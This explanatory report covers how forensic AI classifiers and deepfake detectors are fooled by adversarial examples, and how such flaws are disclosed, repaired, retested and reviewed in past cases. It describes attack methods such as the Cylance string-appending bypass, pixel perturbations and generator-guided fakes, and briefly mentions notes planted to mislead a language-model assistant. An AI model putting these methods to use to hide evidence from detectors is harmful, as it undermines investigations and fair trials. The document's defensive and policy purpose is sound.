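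It is also unclear whom the laboratory should notify. It made its photos using public surrogate models, and they fooled the developer's product, so they may well fool competing products too. If the developer built its classifier on a public model, other companies may have used the same one. The laboratory could have to notify a dozen companies, most of whose products it has never tested.

An embargo protects users while the developer prepares a fix. If no complete fix is possible, waiting for one would keep laboratories unaware of the flaw indefinitely, so the embargo needs a set end date.

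### A vulnerability note without a vendor

In March 2020, CERT/CC published note VU#425163 on neural network classifiers trained in the usual way, by gradient descent. It treats adversarial examples as a flaw in the algorithm itself. In the note's notation, training looks for weights θ that minimise the expected loss

E[L(f(θ, x), y)],

and usually finds an approximate solution θ̂. The note defines the resulting classifier as vulnerable because someone can find an x′ that differs from x by less than "some arbitrary ε" and yet receives an arbitrarily different label.

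The note is too strong if read literally. In the invented 10,000-pixel classifier, no change of less than about 5.1 steps per pixel could hide the pistol, and some defences can guarantee that no attack works within a small budget. The note is more useful as a warning that such classifiers generally have adversarial examples at budgets that matter.

CERT/CC notified no vendors because its note doesn't describe a specific product, and it left the note's severity fields blank. It knew of no specific practical solution, but gave general advice to train and test models on adversarial examples and to add other protections around the models.

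The note is little help to a laboratory that wants a particular product repaired, but it shows that the general weakness has been public since at least 2020. Developers and laboratories therefore cannot reasonably embargo the existence of that weakness. They can embargo only details specific to the product, such as how often an attack succeeds and how to carry it out.

Three of the note's four writers returned to the subject in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021). They used a thought experiment to consider what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, as a few have.

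### When a flaw gets an identifier

A CVE identifier refers to a flaw in a particular product. A separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes types of mistake that can lead to such flaws. MITRE's *CWE-1039*, the entry for adversarial examples, dates from March 2018. It covers a product that automatically recognises complex data, such as images or sound, but does not properly detect or handle inputs altered to make it recognise the wrong thing.

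MITRE allows people to assign this entry to real flaws only after careful review. The entry is broad and has no narrower entries beneath it, so MITRE asks people to look for the underlying mistake first. If an evidence program misses a photo because its image reader discards part of the picture, another entry probably describes the faulty reader better.

People have seldom used the entry. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, which lists the flaws assigned to it, contained only three in July 2026. One involved crafted network traffic that got past a Cisco inspection engine, and another involved misuse of a chatbot. Only the third is plainly a case of altered input causing a recognition error. It affected Windows Hello, which lets people sign in with their face or fingerprint, and allowed an attacker with local access to pass as someone else. Microsoft published the flaw in April 2025, rated its severity as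 medium (5.1 out of 10), and released corrected versions of Windows.

The Windows Hello case shows that a developer can handle an adversarial flaw much like any other security flaw. Windows Hello controls access to a computer, so deceiving it gives an attacker unauthorized access. It is less clear whether a missed photo of a pistol counts as a security impact, because a sorting tool doesn't control access to anything.

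The current rules make it harder to get an identifier for such a tool. Under rule 4.1.6, in force since August 2026, "the ability to bypass inherently imperfect detection" should normally not count as a vulnerability. Exceptions include cases where the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. An evidence classifier that flags 95 percent of ordinary handgun photos is imperfect but not fundamentally ineffective, so a numbering authority could well refuse an identifier for the perturbation attack. It would have more reason to assign one if the attack relied on a separate error in the image reader.

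The developer has considerable influence over whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability, because the CVE Program recommends that numbering authorities agree when a developer decides that its product contains one. Under the program's rules, the authorities should also consider whether flaws can be fixed independently when deciding how many there are. Five attacks on the same model that a developer could address only by retraining it would probably count as one flaw at most.

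NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that vulnerability identifiers usually shouldn't be assigned to individual models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around them. This is reasonable, but it leaves laboratories without a record of a model weakness that can hide evidence. A laboratory that cannot get an identifier should still report the flaw and ask the developer to notify all its customers.

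### The Cylance bypass of 2019

The best-known disclosure of this kind concerned CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used machine learning to judge whether a program was malicious. On 18 July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published a way to fool it. Its researchers had noticed that the product strongly favoured certain programs, including a video game, so they added text strings from the game to the end of malicious files. The strings did not change what the files did, but in Skylight's test they made the product score almost 90 percent of 384 malicious files as harmless.

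The developer, by then part of BlackBerry, responded on 21 July. It confirmed the problem but denied it was a universal bypass, describing it as a technique that could get past one of the product's components in certain circumstances. It had already corrected the scoring on its own servers, and promised to send an updated program to customers' computers over the following days. The company said it had added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC also published a note on the flaw, listing versions from before 21 July as affected.

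This classifier trusted material from a few programs too much, which was a fairly specific fault for the developer to correct. A perturbation that spreads small changes over a whole photo gives a developer much less specific information about what to fix. The three-day response would also be hard to match in forensics. BlackBerry could change its servers overnight, but many evidence programs run offline, and laboratories need to validate a new model before installing it.

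The two sides could have disagreed less over the word "universal" if both had given the counts behind the result. Skylight had tested the file classifier, but a customer's protection also depended on the product's other components. A laboratory can avoid a similar dispute by confirming that the failures it found also occur in the full product.

### Altered DNA files in 2026

A more recent case from forensic science concerned tampering with data files after a laboratory machine had created them, rather than adversarial examples. Its disclosure history is still useful because it involved crime laboratories, a dominant supplier and a flaw that could affect old convictions.

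Machines called genetic analysers measure the DNA in a sample and store the signal in an .fsa or .hid file. Each peak in the signal is a short series of whole numbers. Analysis software plots the peaks as a chart, which examiners interpret as a DNA profile. The older .fsa files have no encryption. The .hid files have some, but the key has been online since October 2013, and anyone who has it can open a file, change it and encrypt it again.

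Nathan Adams, a systems engineer at a DNA consulting company, and three colleagues showed that they could rewrite the signal. They added one person's signal to another's so that a sample from one person looked like a mixture of two, swapped the signals of two files, and made signals stronger or weaker. None of the three analysis programs they tried flagged the changes. Timms reports in *The Wall Street Journal* that Adams used Anthropic's Claude to write the code and first altered a file successfully after about 45 minutes.

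| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May 2025 | The team edits the descriptive data in a .hid file, but does not establish whether the DNA signal is vulnerable |
| 21 April 2026 | With Claude's help, it begins work on altering the signal in .fsa files |
| 26 April | It does the same for .hid files |
| 1 May | It reports the flaw to the supplier, Thermo Fisher Scientific |
| July | Thermo Fisher acknowledges the flaw privately and indicates that it is working on a fix |
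| 31 July | Thermo Fisher publishes a security bulletin and software updates |
| 1 August | The team publishes its findings |
| 5 August | CVE-2026-17583 becomes public |

The last date comes from *CVE-2026-17583* (2026), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. CISA and CERT/CC helped with the disclosure. The team had agreed to wait 92 days instead of the usual 45 because so many laboratories use the machines.

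Thermo Fisher issued its bulletin after the newspaper contacted it, as Timms reports, but the call was probably not the main cause. The company issued the bulletin one day before the 92 days ended on 1 August. It released updates for five products at the same time, which it could hardly have written in response to a journalist's question. The call may have affected the exact timing or the wording.

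Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Unknown File Modification Risk for Applied Biosystems™ Human Identification Software* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity, at 8.2 out of 10. It says that someone who circumvented a laboratory's controls could make "nearly undetectable" changes. The updates add digital signatures, which let a laboratory verify that nobody has changed a file since the software signed it. The company recommends a secure chain of custody, encrypted storage and restricted access for customers who cannot install the updates. It also thanks Adams, two of his colleagues and CISA for finding and reporting the problem.

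The bulletin has the main parts of a good advisory, including a list of affected versions and measures for customers who cannot update. It also states that three older products will get no update because the company no longer supports them. This matters because a forensic laboratory may have to defend results from a machine it retired years ago. The signatures cannot authenticate files that older software produced without them.

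Thermo Fisher told customers that it knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw. This offers little reassurance, because the researchers found no reliable way to detect tampering after the fact. Better reasons not to assume widespread abuse are that an attacker would need access to a laboratory's systems and a good understanding of DNA testing, and that the flaw does not affect the physical sample, which a laboratory could retest if enough of it remains.

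### What to publish and what to withhold

Adams and colleagues published their code as well as their findings. They argued that people take a demonstration more seriously than an idea, that laboratories can more easily prevent and detect an attack they expect, and that a DNA analyst could recreate the work in a few hours with Claude and ordinary analysis software. The last argument is strong, because withholding code that is so easy to recreate would delay an attacker very little. The first is a weaker reason for releasing code the day after the updates, since a video or a supervised demonstration would also have shown that the attack worked. The group's white paper, also called *The DNAForge Vulnerability* (2026), notes that someone with forensic knowledge but no specialist programming skills can "trivially" alter files with the team's tool.

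The case for withholding attack code is stronger for evidence classifiers, because a suspect already controls the phone that holds the images, whereas someone who wants to alter DNA files has to get into a laboratory's systems. A working program that alters photos to fool a named product would be useful to any suspect who could run it. So would a note proven to mislead a language-model assistant, like those Breitinger and colleagues planted in their demonstrations. As long as laboratories use the old release, publishing such attacks can help anyone who still has time to edit their files before police seize their devices.

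Defendants have an equally strong reason to want the information, because the flaw may have hidden evidence that helps them or produced a false match. In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to give the defence favourable evidence that matters to guilt or punishment, and later decisions extend this to evidence held by others acting for the government in the case, including the police. A police laboratory therefore cannot promise a developer that it will keep the flaw secret from everyone. Its embargo agreement should allow it to inform prosecutors, and through them the defence, whenever the flaw could affect a case.

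Other laboratories need to know which results to doubt and what to do differently, but reaching all of them is difficult. Sarah Chu, a forensic policy specialist who worked on the DNA project, told Timms that the United States has no central national regulator for forensic science, and that security measures therefore vary across more than 200 laboratories. The developer's customer list may be the only complete set of addresses, so the laboratory should ask the developer to send the warning and confirm that it has done so.

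These interests conflict less than they seem to, because the various readers need different information.

| Information | Developer | Laboratories that use the product | Defence in an affected case | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions and kinds of evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured loss, with counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interim measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they reveal the attack |
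| General type of attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually after a fix |
| Altered files and attack code | Yes | On request, for testing | Yes, if needed, under a court order that limits sharing | Not while the attack still works on releases in use |

Withholding the code prevents outsiders from checking whether the flaw is as serious as the finder claims or whether the fix works. The laboratory can reduce this problem by giving the files to a coordinator or to a second laboratory independent of the developer, and publishing what that laboratory finds.

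Flaws that can be exploited with simple edits are the hardest to disclose. Anyone who reads that "the program often misses dark photos" knows how to evade it, but examiners need that warning, and a vaguer one would be useless to them. It is probably best to warn laboratories privately first, give them a few weeks to lower their thresholds or sample more unflagged photos, and then publish. A warning sent to several hundred laboratories may leak, so the plan should not depend on keeping it secret for longer than those few weeks.

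### Better reporting channels and legal protection

Researchers have proposed reporting systems that would suit machine learning better. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper on general-purpose AI by a large group led by Shayne Longpre, recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security problems, and a central body to pass reports to every developer that a flaw might affect. Of these, the central body would help most with evidence classifiers, because a laboratory that found a flaw in one product would no longer have to guess which others share it. The body would have to handle reports securely, though, because a store of working attacks on police tools would be a valuable target.

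The group also asked developers to offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Testers have reason to want one. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits some unauthorised access to computers, and copyright law restricts breaking the technical locks on software. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has directed its prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research, but this does not prevent a company from suing. The copyright restriction has an exemption for good-faith security research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a separate exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI, and the Librarian of Congress adopted its recommendations.

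A laboratory that tests its own licensed copy on its own computer faces little risk of a charge of unauthorised access. Its main risk is breaching its contract, which may restrict testing, publishing the results or sharing them with other customers. Outside researchers and defence experts face more legal risk because they may have no licence.

Under the CVE rules, a company that assigns identifiers for its own products must let people request one without accepting terms that restrict its assignment or publication. If it does not, it loses its right to decide first whether to assign one, and the finder can go to another authority. The rule prevents a company from using a confidentiality agreement to control the identifier, but not from enforcing a contract the finder has already signed.

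Public laboratories can negotiate better terms before they buy, while the developer still wants the sale. The contract could permit adversarial testing, name a security contact, set a maximum embargo period, and allow the laboratory to share results with courts, other laboratories and an independent tester. It could also require the developer to warn every customer within a fixed number of days of confirming a flaw that affects evidence.

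## Repairing the tool, retesting it and reviewing past cases

After a developer confirms a flaw, it has to choose a repair. Only the developer can retrain the model, but a laboratory can change the threshold or its review procedure the same day. Every repair has a drawback, usually more computing time, more false matches or more work for examiners, and no known repair removes adversarial examples altogether.

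### Training the model on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Formally, the developer looks for the weights θ that achieve

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε} L(f(θ, x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The developer usually approximates it with projected gradient descent. The outer minimization is ordinary training, but on this worst-case loss instead of the loss on the unaltered picture. Mądry and colleagues trained their resistant networks this way.

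The invented 10,000-pixel classifier is simple enough that the inner problem can be solved exactly. At ε = 8/255, the worst perturbation lowers the pistol's logit by 3.14 and raises its loss from 0.13 to 1.42. Adversarial training reduces this higher loss, which ordinary training does not use, mainly by shrinking weights that do little to separate weapons from other objects. Suppose it halves the mean weight to 0.005 and the unaltered photo keeps its logit of 2.0. The same attack now lowers the logit only to 0.43, so the program still flags the pistol at a probability threshold of 0.5. A change of just over 10.2 steps per pixel would still hide it.

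With seven attack steps per picture, the search inside the loop makes training take about eight times as much computation. The model also tends to become less accurate on ordinary pictures. In the work by Mądry and colleagues, a network classified 95.2 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos correctly after ordinary training and 87.3 percent after adversarial training. The protection applies mainly to the norm and budget used in training, so a model trained against faint grain may still miss a pistol with a sticker on its grip.

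Results have improved since then. RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and by the end of 2024 its strongest entries included a network by Bartoldson and colleagues that classified 93.7 percent of CIFAR-10 photos correctly before an attack and 73.7 percent under attack at ε = 8/255. A technique called MeanSparse raised accuracy under attack to about 75 percent. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, the best networks of that time reached about 60 percent under attack. These research models sort everyday objects, and an attack still succeeds on roughly a fifth of the CIFAR-10 photos that the Bartoldson network otherwise classifies correctly. A developer that claims much better figures for a weapons category should be able to show that its testing was unusually thorough.

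### Cleaning up the picture first

Input purification adds a clean-up step before the classifier, such as mild blurring, JPEG compression or rebuilding the picture with an image generator. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, and the program cleans only a working copy, so the preserved original doesn't change. But cleaning strong enough to remove a perturbation may also remove evidence, such as a small pistol in the background.

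*Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (Fatima, Khan and Behzad, 2025) recounts an early success for this approach. Guo and colleagues tried cleaning up inputs by cropping, compressing and smoothing them. Their best combinations blocked about 90 percent of strong black-box attacks and about 60 percent of strong attacks by someone who knew more about the system. Athalye and colleagues later designed an attack that accounted for the clean-up step, and it reduced the accuracy of the same kind of defence to zero.

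Purification is particularly unsuitable for authenticity detectors, because the traces they measure are also faint. Fatima and colleagues cite research in which diffusion purification hid forgeries from several detectors while the pictures still looked natural. A laboratory that purified a disputed photo before testing it could therefore destroy the evidence of forgery in its working copy.

### Changing the threshold or sending items to a person

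Lowering the threshold is the quickest repair. In the earlier invented test, the program flagged only 38 of 200 altered handgun photos at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.3 it might flag 90 of them, but it might also flag 6 percent of harmless photos instead of 2 percent. On the seller's phone, the examiner would have about 2,400 false matches to review instead of 798. The lower threshold helps against a suspect who altered the photos without seeing the program's scores, but an attacker with a copy of the program can alter each photo further until its score falls below the new threshold.

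The laboratory can instead keep the threshold and have a person review doubtful items. An item might count as doubtful if its score falls between 0.3 and 0.5, if two models disagree about it, or if its score changes sharply after light compression. If 3 percent of the phone's 40,000 photos meet one of these conditions, an examiner will need 100 minutes to review them at five seconds each.

Abstention is a model's refusal to decide. To measure whether it works, a tester ranks the results by confidence, removes the least confident, and checks how far the error rate falls among the rest. Fatima and colleagues report very few errors among the results that their detector kept. The test should also include adversarial examples designed to make the model wrong with high confidence, since those would never reach the examiner. Checking a random sample of confident results provides some protection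 against them.

### Detectors that combine several traces

An attack that removes one trace may leave another, so a second detector that measures something different may catch fakes that the first misses. Suppose the first misses 20 percent of altered fakes and the second misses 30 percent. If their errors are independent and the laboratory investigates anything that either flags, only 6 percent of the fakes escape both. If the second misses every fake that the first misses, 20 percent escape both. Using both detectors also adds false alarms. If each flags 5 percent of genuine pictures, together they flag nearly 10 percent, again assuming independence.

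In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) first measured how badly recent detectors needed repair. They ran seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on fakes from an attack that Abdullah and colleagues had published in 2024. The attack adjusts the image generator itself rather than adding noise to a finished picture. It uses a surrogate detector as a guide and continues until the generator produces pictures that fit a written description and pass as real.

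| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Accuracy on the attack pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 100% | 50.0% |
| Directionality | 98.9% | 48.7% |
| Upsampling | 95.2% | 54.8% |
| D³ | 86.7% | 81.9% |

The other three scored between 50 and 66 percent on the attack pictures. The attack may not have caused the whole drop, because the ordinary pictures came from different collections. D³, for instance, scored lower on pictures from a generator customised to make sharper images (68.6 percent) than it did under attack.

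The team then rebuilt D³ to use more kinds of trace. The new version also cuts a copy of the picture into patches, shuffles and rotates them so that the scene no longer makes sense, and examines the result. It also examines the noise left after a denoising program has removed the content. It then applies a frequency transform to the features from all these sources and computes four statistics, including kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. Accuracy on the attack pictures rose from 81.9 to 97.15 percent. The team also added one or two of these parts to five older detectors, and the worst loss of recall among them fell from 88.35 to 23.3 percentage points.

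Some of the improvement in D³ may have come from its new training data. The team retrained it partly on ordinary fakes from the collection that Abdullah and colleagues had used, while the 81.9 percent score came from the published version, which did not have that retraining. The attack pictures were also made before the repair, so they were not designed to defeat it. The repair relies partly on current attacks leaving kurtosis mostly unchanged, and an attacker who knew this could add kurtosis to the search. The test also left out two attacks that add noise, because they degraded the pictures, so it provides no evidence about pixel perturbations.

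Fatima and colleagues combined a network that interprets a picture's content with one that measures the faint traces left by editing. They trained both on a version of adversarial training that uses a list of edits instead of a norm. For each training picture, the software tries several edits from the list and keeps the most damaging:

t* = argmax_{t ∈ K} L(f(t(x)), y).

Here K is the set of edits tried, which may include recompression, slight resizing, smoothing, colour shifts and processing like that of a social media app. The finished detector averages its scores over several copies of a picture, each with slight random alterations. The team reports that the detector ranked fakes above genuine pictures almost perfectly under every attack tested. The hardest edit was removing a picture's noise and adding artificial grain. But the attacks came from the same families of edits as the training.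 An adaptive attacker would search for an edit outside the list, and could also average over the random alterations.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to get a mathematical guarantee for a large network. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 size below

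R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the reported label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 0.99 it gives about 2.326, because 99 percent of a normal distribution lies below that point.

Suppose σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and 99 percent of the noisy copies of a pistol photo get the label "weapon". Then pA = 0.99, pB = 0.01, and

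R = 0.125 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 0.58.

The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. After a small shift, the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the share of copies labelled "weapon" cannot fall much. In the worst case, a shift of 0.58 could lower that share to one half.

A radius of 0.58 is small for a photograph. Changing every colour value by 8 steps in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has an L2 size of about 12.2, which is 21 times the guaranteed radius. Even turning a single pixel from black to white has a size of 1.73. The guarantee therefore does not cover stickers, heavy darkening, cropping or most of the perturbations in the earlier tests. It applies only to the resized picture that the model receives, and it means only that the label will stay the same. If the program misses the unaltered pistol, it may reliably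 miss slightly altered versions too.

The radius would cover some attacks on media detectors. Carlini and Farid got almost 90 percent of fakes past a detector by changing 4 percent of the pixels by one step out of 255, a change of about 0.30 in a picture of this size. But noise with σ = 0.25 typically changes pixels by about 64 steps, which would probably hide the traces such a detector needs.

Object classifiers tolerate noise better, but they lose accuracy too. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of ImageNet photos. The method is also slow, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a real network and the program has to estimate it from samples. To establish with 99.9 percent confidence that pA is at least 0.99, the program needs 688 noisy copies of a photo, all with the same label. For 40,000 photos, that is more than 27 million classifications.

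### Testing the repair

A retest has to cover the original failures, new attacks on the repaired tool, and ordinary performance on each type of evidence. Suppose the developer of the image-sorting program uses adversarial training and sends the laboratory a new release. The laboratory sets the new release's threshold so that it flags 2 percent of harmless photos, as the old one did.

| Test files | Flagged by the old release | Flagged by the new release |
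|---|---|---|
| 200 unaltered handgun photos | 190 | 188 |
| The 200 altered files from the first test | 38 | 176 |
| 200 files from a fresh attack on the new release | not tested | 104 |

The second row shows that the developer has dealt with the files the laboratory sent. The third row is a better measure of the repair. The fresh attack hid about 45 percent of the photos the new release normally finds, compared with 80 percent in the first test, so the repair helped but left a serious weakness.

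When retesting, the tester should keep the threat model from the first test but redesign the attack to get past the repair. One way is to adversarially train the surrogate models as well. Shahjahan and colleagues warn that examples made on such a surrogate can still significantly weaken an adversarially trained detector.

The repair looks worse when the same 200 photos are broken down by type than it does in the first row, where it appears to have almost no downside.

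| Unaltered handgun photos | Number | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun in plain view | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| Dim room | 40 | 36 | 39 |
| Screenshot | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Handgun partly covered by a hand | 40 | 37 | 32 |

The new release may be worse at recognising partly covered guns, but forty photos are too few to be sure. The laboratory should test it on a larger set of such photos before using it in casework. It should also compare the two releases photo by photo. Both might find the same 181 photos, while the new release misses nine that the old one found and finds seven that the old one missed. The total would fall by only two, but any of those nine could be the only picture of a weapon in somebody's case.

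Developers of other forensic software already make comparisons of this kind. STRmix, a probabilistic genotyping program, reports a likelihood ratio for whether a named person contributed to a DNA sample. After finding a fault in version 2.3.07, STRmix (2020) compared that version's results with those of version 2.3.08, plotting known contributors separately from non-contributors. The ratios hardly changed for known contributors but varied more for non-contributors, a difference that pooling the two groups could have hidden.

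A developer and a laboratory may also disagree about which changes are small. In its notes on version 2.4.08, STRmix describes all the changes in a trial as small, including the largest, in which a likelihood ratio fell from 114 to 0.2. Both figures are modest for DNA evidence, but the change moved the result from favouring the prosecution to favouring the defence.

### Keeping a record of versions

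A laboratory cannot review past cases unless it knows which software release handled each one. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, lists fifteen coding faults and the versions they affected. A single cutoff date would not separate the affected versions from the rest. One fault occurs only in version 2.3.07. Another occurs in version 2.0 and in every version from 2.4 to 2.7.0, because the developers corrected it in the 2.3 series and then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient.

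That second fault arose when a count exceeded 2,147,483,647, the largest number the program could store for it. It was rare, and most affected calculations stopped with an error message, but a few finished with a wrong result. A test that deliberately exceeded the limit, run on every release, would probably have caught the fault when it returned. For the same reason, a laboratory should keep the altered files from every confirmed flaw among its test pictures, even years after the repair.

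The version number may not be enough to identify affected results, because some STRmix faults appeared only with particular settings. In one, versions 2.6.0 to 2.6.2 could change a setting unexpectedly, depending partly on the speed of the computer. The program's report included the value it had used, so a reviewer could still find the affected results. An evidence classifier should save similar information for every run, including the threshold, active categories and a cryptographic hash of the model file. A developer might replace the model without changing the product's version number, and the hash would show the change.

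The laboratory should also keep a working copy of each old release, with any licence needed to run it. Without that copy, the laboratory can run the new release on a phone from 2024 but cannot reproduce what the examiner saw at the time.

### Finding the cases that a flaw may have affected

If the records show that the flawed release processed 600 phones, the laboratory needs to know how the classifier's output affected each case, because the same error can matter greatly in one case and hardly at all in another.

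In 40 of the cases, a score or match went before a court or appeared in an expert's report. Reviewers take these first, starting with those in which someone is still in custody. A case belongs in this group if a witness relied on a face match or an authenticity score, because the court may have had no independent way to check the result.

In another 310 cases, the output served as a lead. If the program flagged a photo and an examiner opened it and saw a pistol, the photo is the evidence, and a fault in the program's score doesn't change what it shows. But a wrong lead can still produce unreliable evidence. For example, police may have shown a wrongly matched man's picture to a witness, who then identified him. The laboratory should ask investigators what they did with the match.

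In the remaining 250 cases, the program found nothing relevant. A review can easily overlook these cases, since some never reached a prosecutor and nobody is appealing. They may be the group most affected by a flaw that hides evidence. Missed evidence could also favour the defence, so reviewers should look for it in the other 350 cases too.

Next, the laboratory runs the preserved data through the old release, to check that it can reproduce the original result, and then through the new one. It compares the two lists of flagged files and sends the differences to an examiner who doesn't know which release flagged which file. If each of the 250 phones holds 40,000 photos, there are 10 million to process. If the new release flags 0.5 percent that the old one did not, the examiner has 50,000 photos to review, which takes about 70 hours at five seconds each. Reviewers should keep the old results,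 since the new release may miss items that the old one found.

The repaired tool still misses some altered photos, so a past case is not fully cleared even if a second run finds nothing further. The laboratory can report that result along with the measured success rate of the new attack on the repaired tool. For the most serious cases, it may have to review the files by hand.

The laboratory should tell prosecutors and the defence about affected cases without waiting for the whole review to finish. The notice should state the release and the period of use, what the output contributed to the case, both sets of results, and how a defence expert can access the preserved data. It should include results that the laboratory considers harmless, because a lawyer who knows the rest of the evidence may see that they matter. Ethics rules in many US states require prosecutors to disclose new, credible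 evidence if it makes a convicted person's innocence reasonably likely. Few results from a second run will meet that standard by themselves, so a laboratory shouldn't use that standard to decide whom to tell.

### How laboratories handled a fault in STRmix

The best-documented precedent concerns the second fault on the STRmix list, which became widely known through an Australian newspaper report in 2015. It did not involve AI or an attack. According to STRmix (2016), Queensland Health reported the problem to Forensic Science South Australia in December 2014. Within a week, the developers corrected the program, notified every customer and supplied a new version.

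The fault affected only samples interpreted as mixtures from three or four people, and it arose only when the analyst assumed one known contributor, compared a person of interest and left at least one contributor unknown. It also required that the unknown contributor could have the same DNA profile as the assumed one, which could happen if the analyst assumed too many contributors. The developers had not specifically tested this unusual combination.

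Laboratories could search their records for those circumstances and recalculate only the matching cases. Forensic Science South Australia found 15 affected calculations among about 17,000, and every correction favoured the defendant. It reissued five statements containing six likelihood ratios. The largest change among them reduced a ratio from about 13 million to about 500,000. Another ratio fell from about 2, which is very weak support for the prosecution, to 1, which supports neither side.

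New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research identified seven profiles for further review among about 3,700. In five, the ratio fell by a factor of about ten. In the other two, the strength of the evidence dropped one level on the verbal scale that experts use in court. The institute decided that neither drop was significant in the context of its case, and it reissued no statements. South Australia's approach seems better, because it reissued statements even for slight corrections, for transparency, and did not let the laboratory that made the error decide whether it was significant.

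STRmix's developer said it knew of no false inclusion or retrial in Australia or New Zealand that had resulted from the fault. It gave no number of affected cases for Queensland, where the problem came to light. It later wrote in a summary that very few changed ratios occurred "outside Queensland", which leaves open how many occurred in Queensland.

Reviewing past cases would be harder for an evidence classifier than it was for STRmix. The STRmix developers could describe exactly when their fault occurred, so laboratories could use their records to rule out thousands of cases. Nobody can do the same for adversarial examples, because any photo on any phone might be one. The correct STRmix formula also gave a definite new ratio for each DNA sample, while a retrained classifier would produce different labels that include new errors.

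### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

No US federal rule of evidence specifically covers AI output. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. It applies when an expert relies on a classifier, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap.

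The first draft would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence. It was open to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) mentions two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Some people thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

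On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and revised the text for further study. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

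According to the note attached to the draft, a judge would usually consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. The judge would also consider whether the opposing party and evaluators independent of the developer have access to the system. A laboratory that has kept old releases and the settings for each run could answer many of these questions.

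The rule governs only what a party offers in court, so it would probably have little effect on triage. When a classifier leads an examiner to a photo of a pistol, the prosecution can offer the photo without mentioning the score. The rule also would not help a defendant if the classifier missed evidence in their favour.

The proposal has made little progress since May. The committee above Furman's returned it for more work in June, and experts discussed it in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. In early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take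 effect for more than three years.

The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. It would apply to a claim like the handgun seller's, that a video of a sale is AI-generated. The seller would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the video. The prosecution would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic. A flag from a detector might help the seller meet the first requirement, so the detector's rate of false alarms on genuine phone videos would matter to both sides. The committee has seen little need for the rule so far. In a survey of 931 federal judges, only 15 reported dealing with a deepfake issue.
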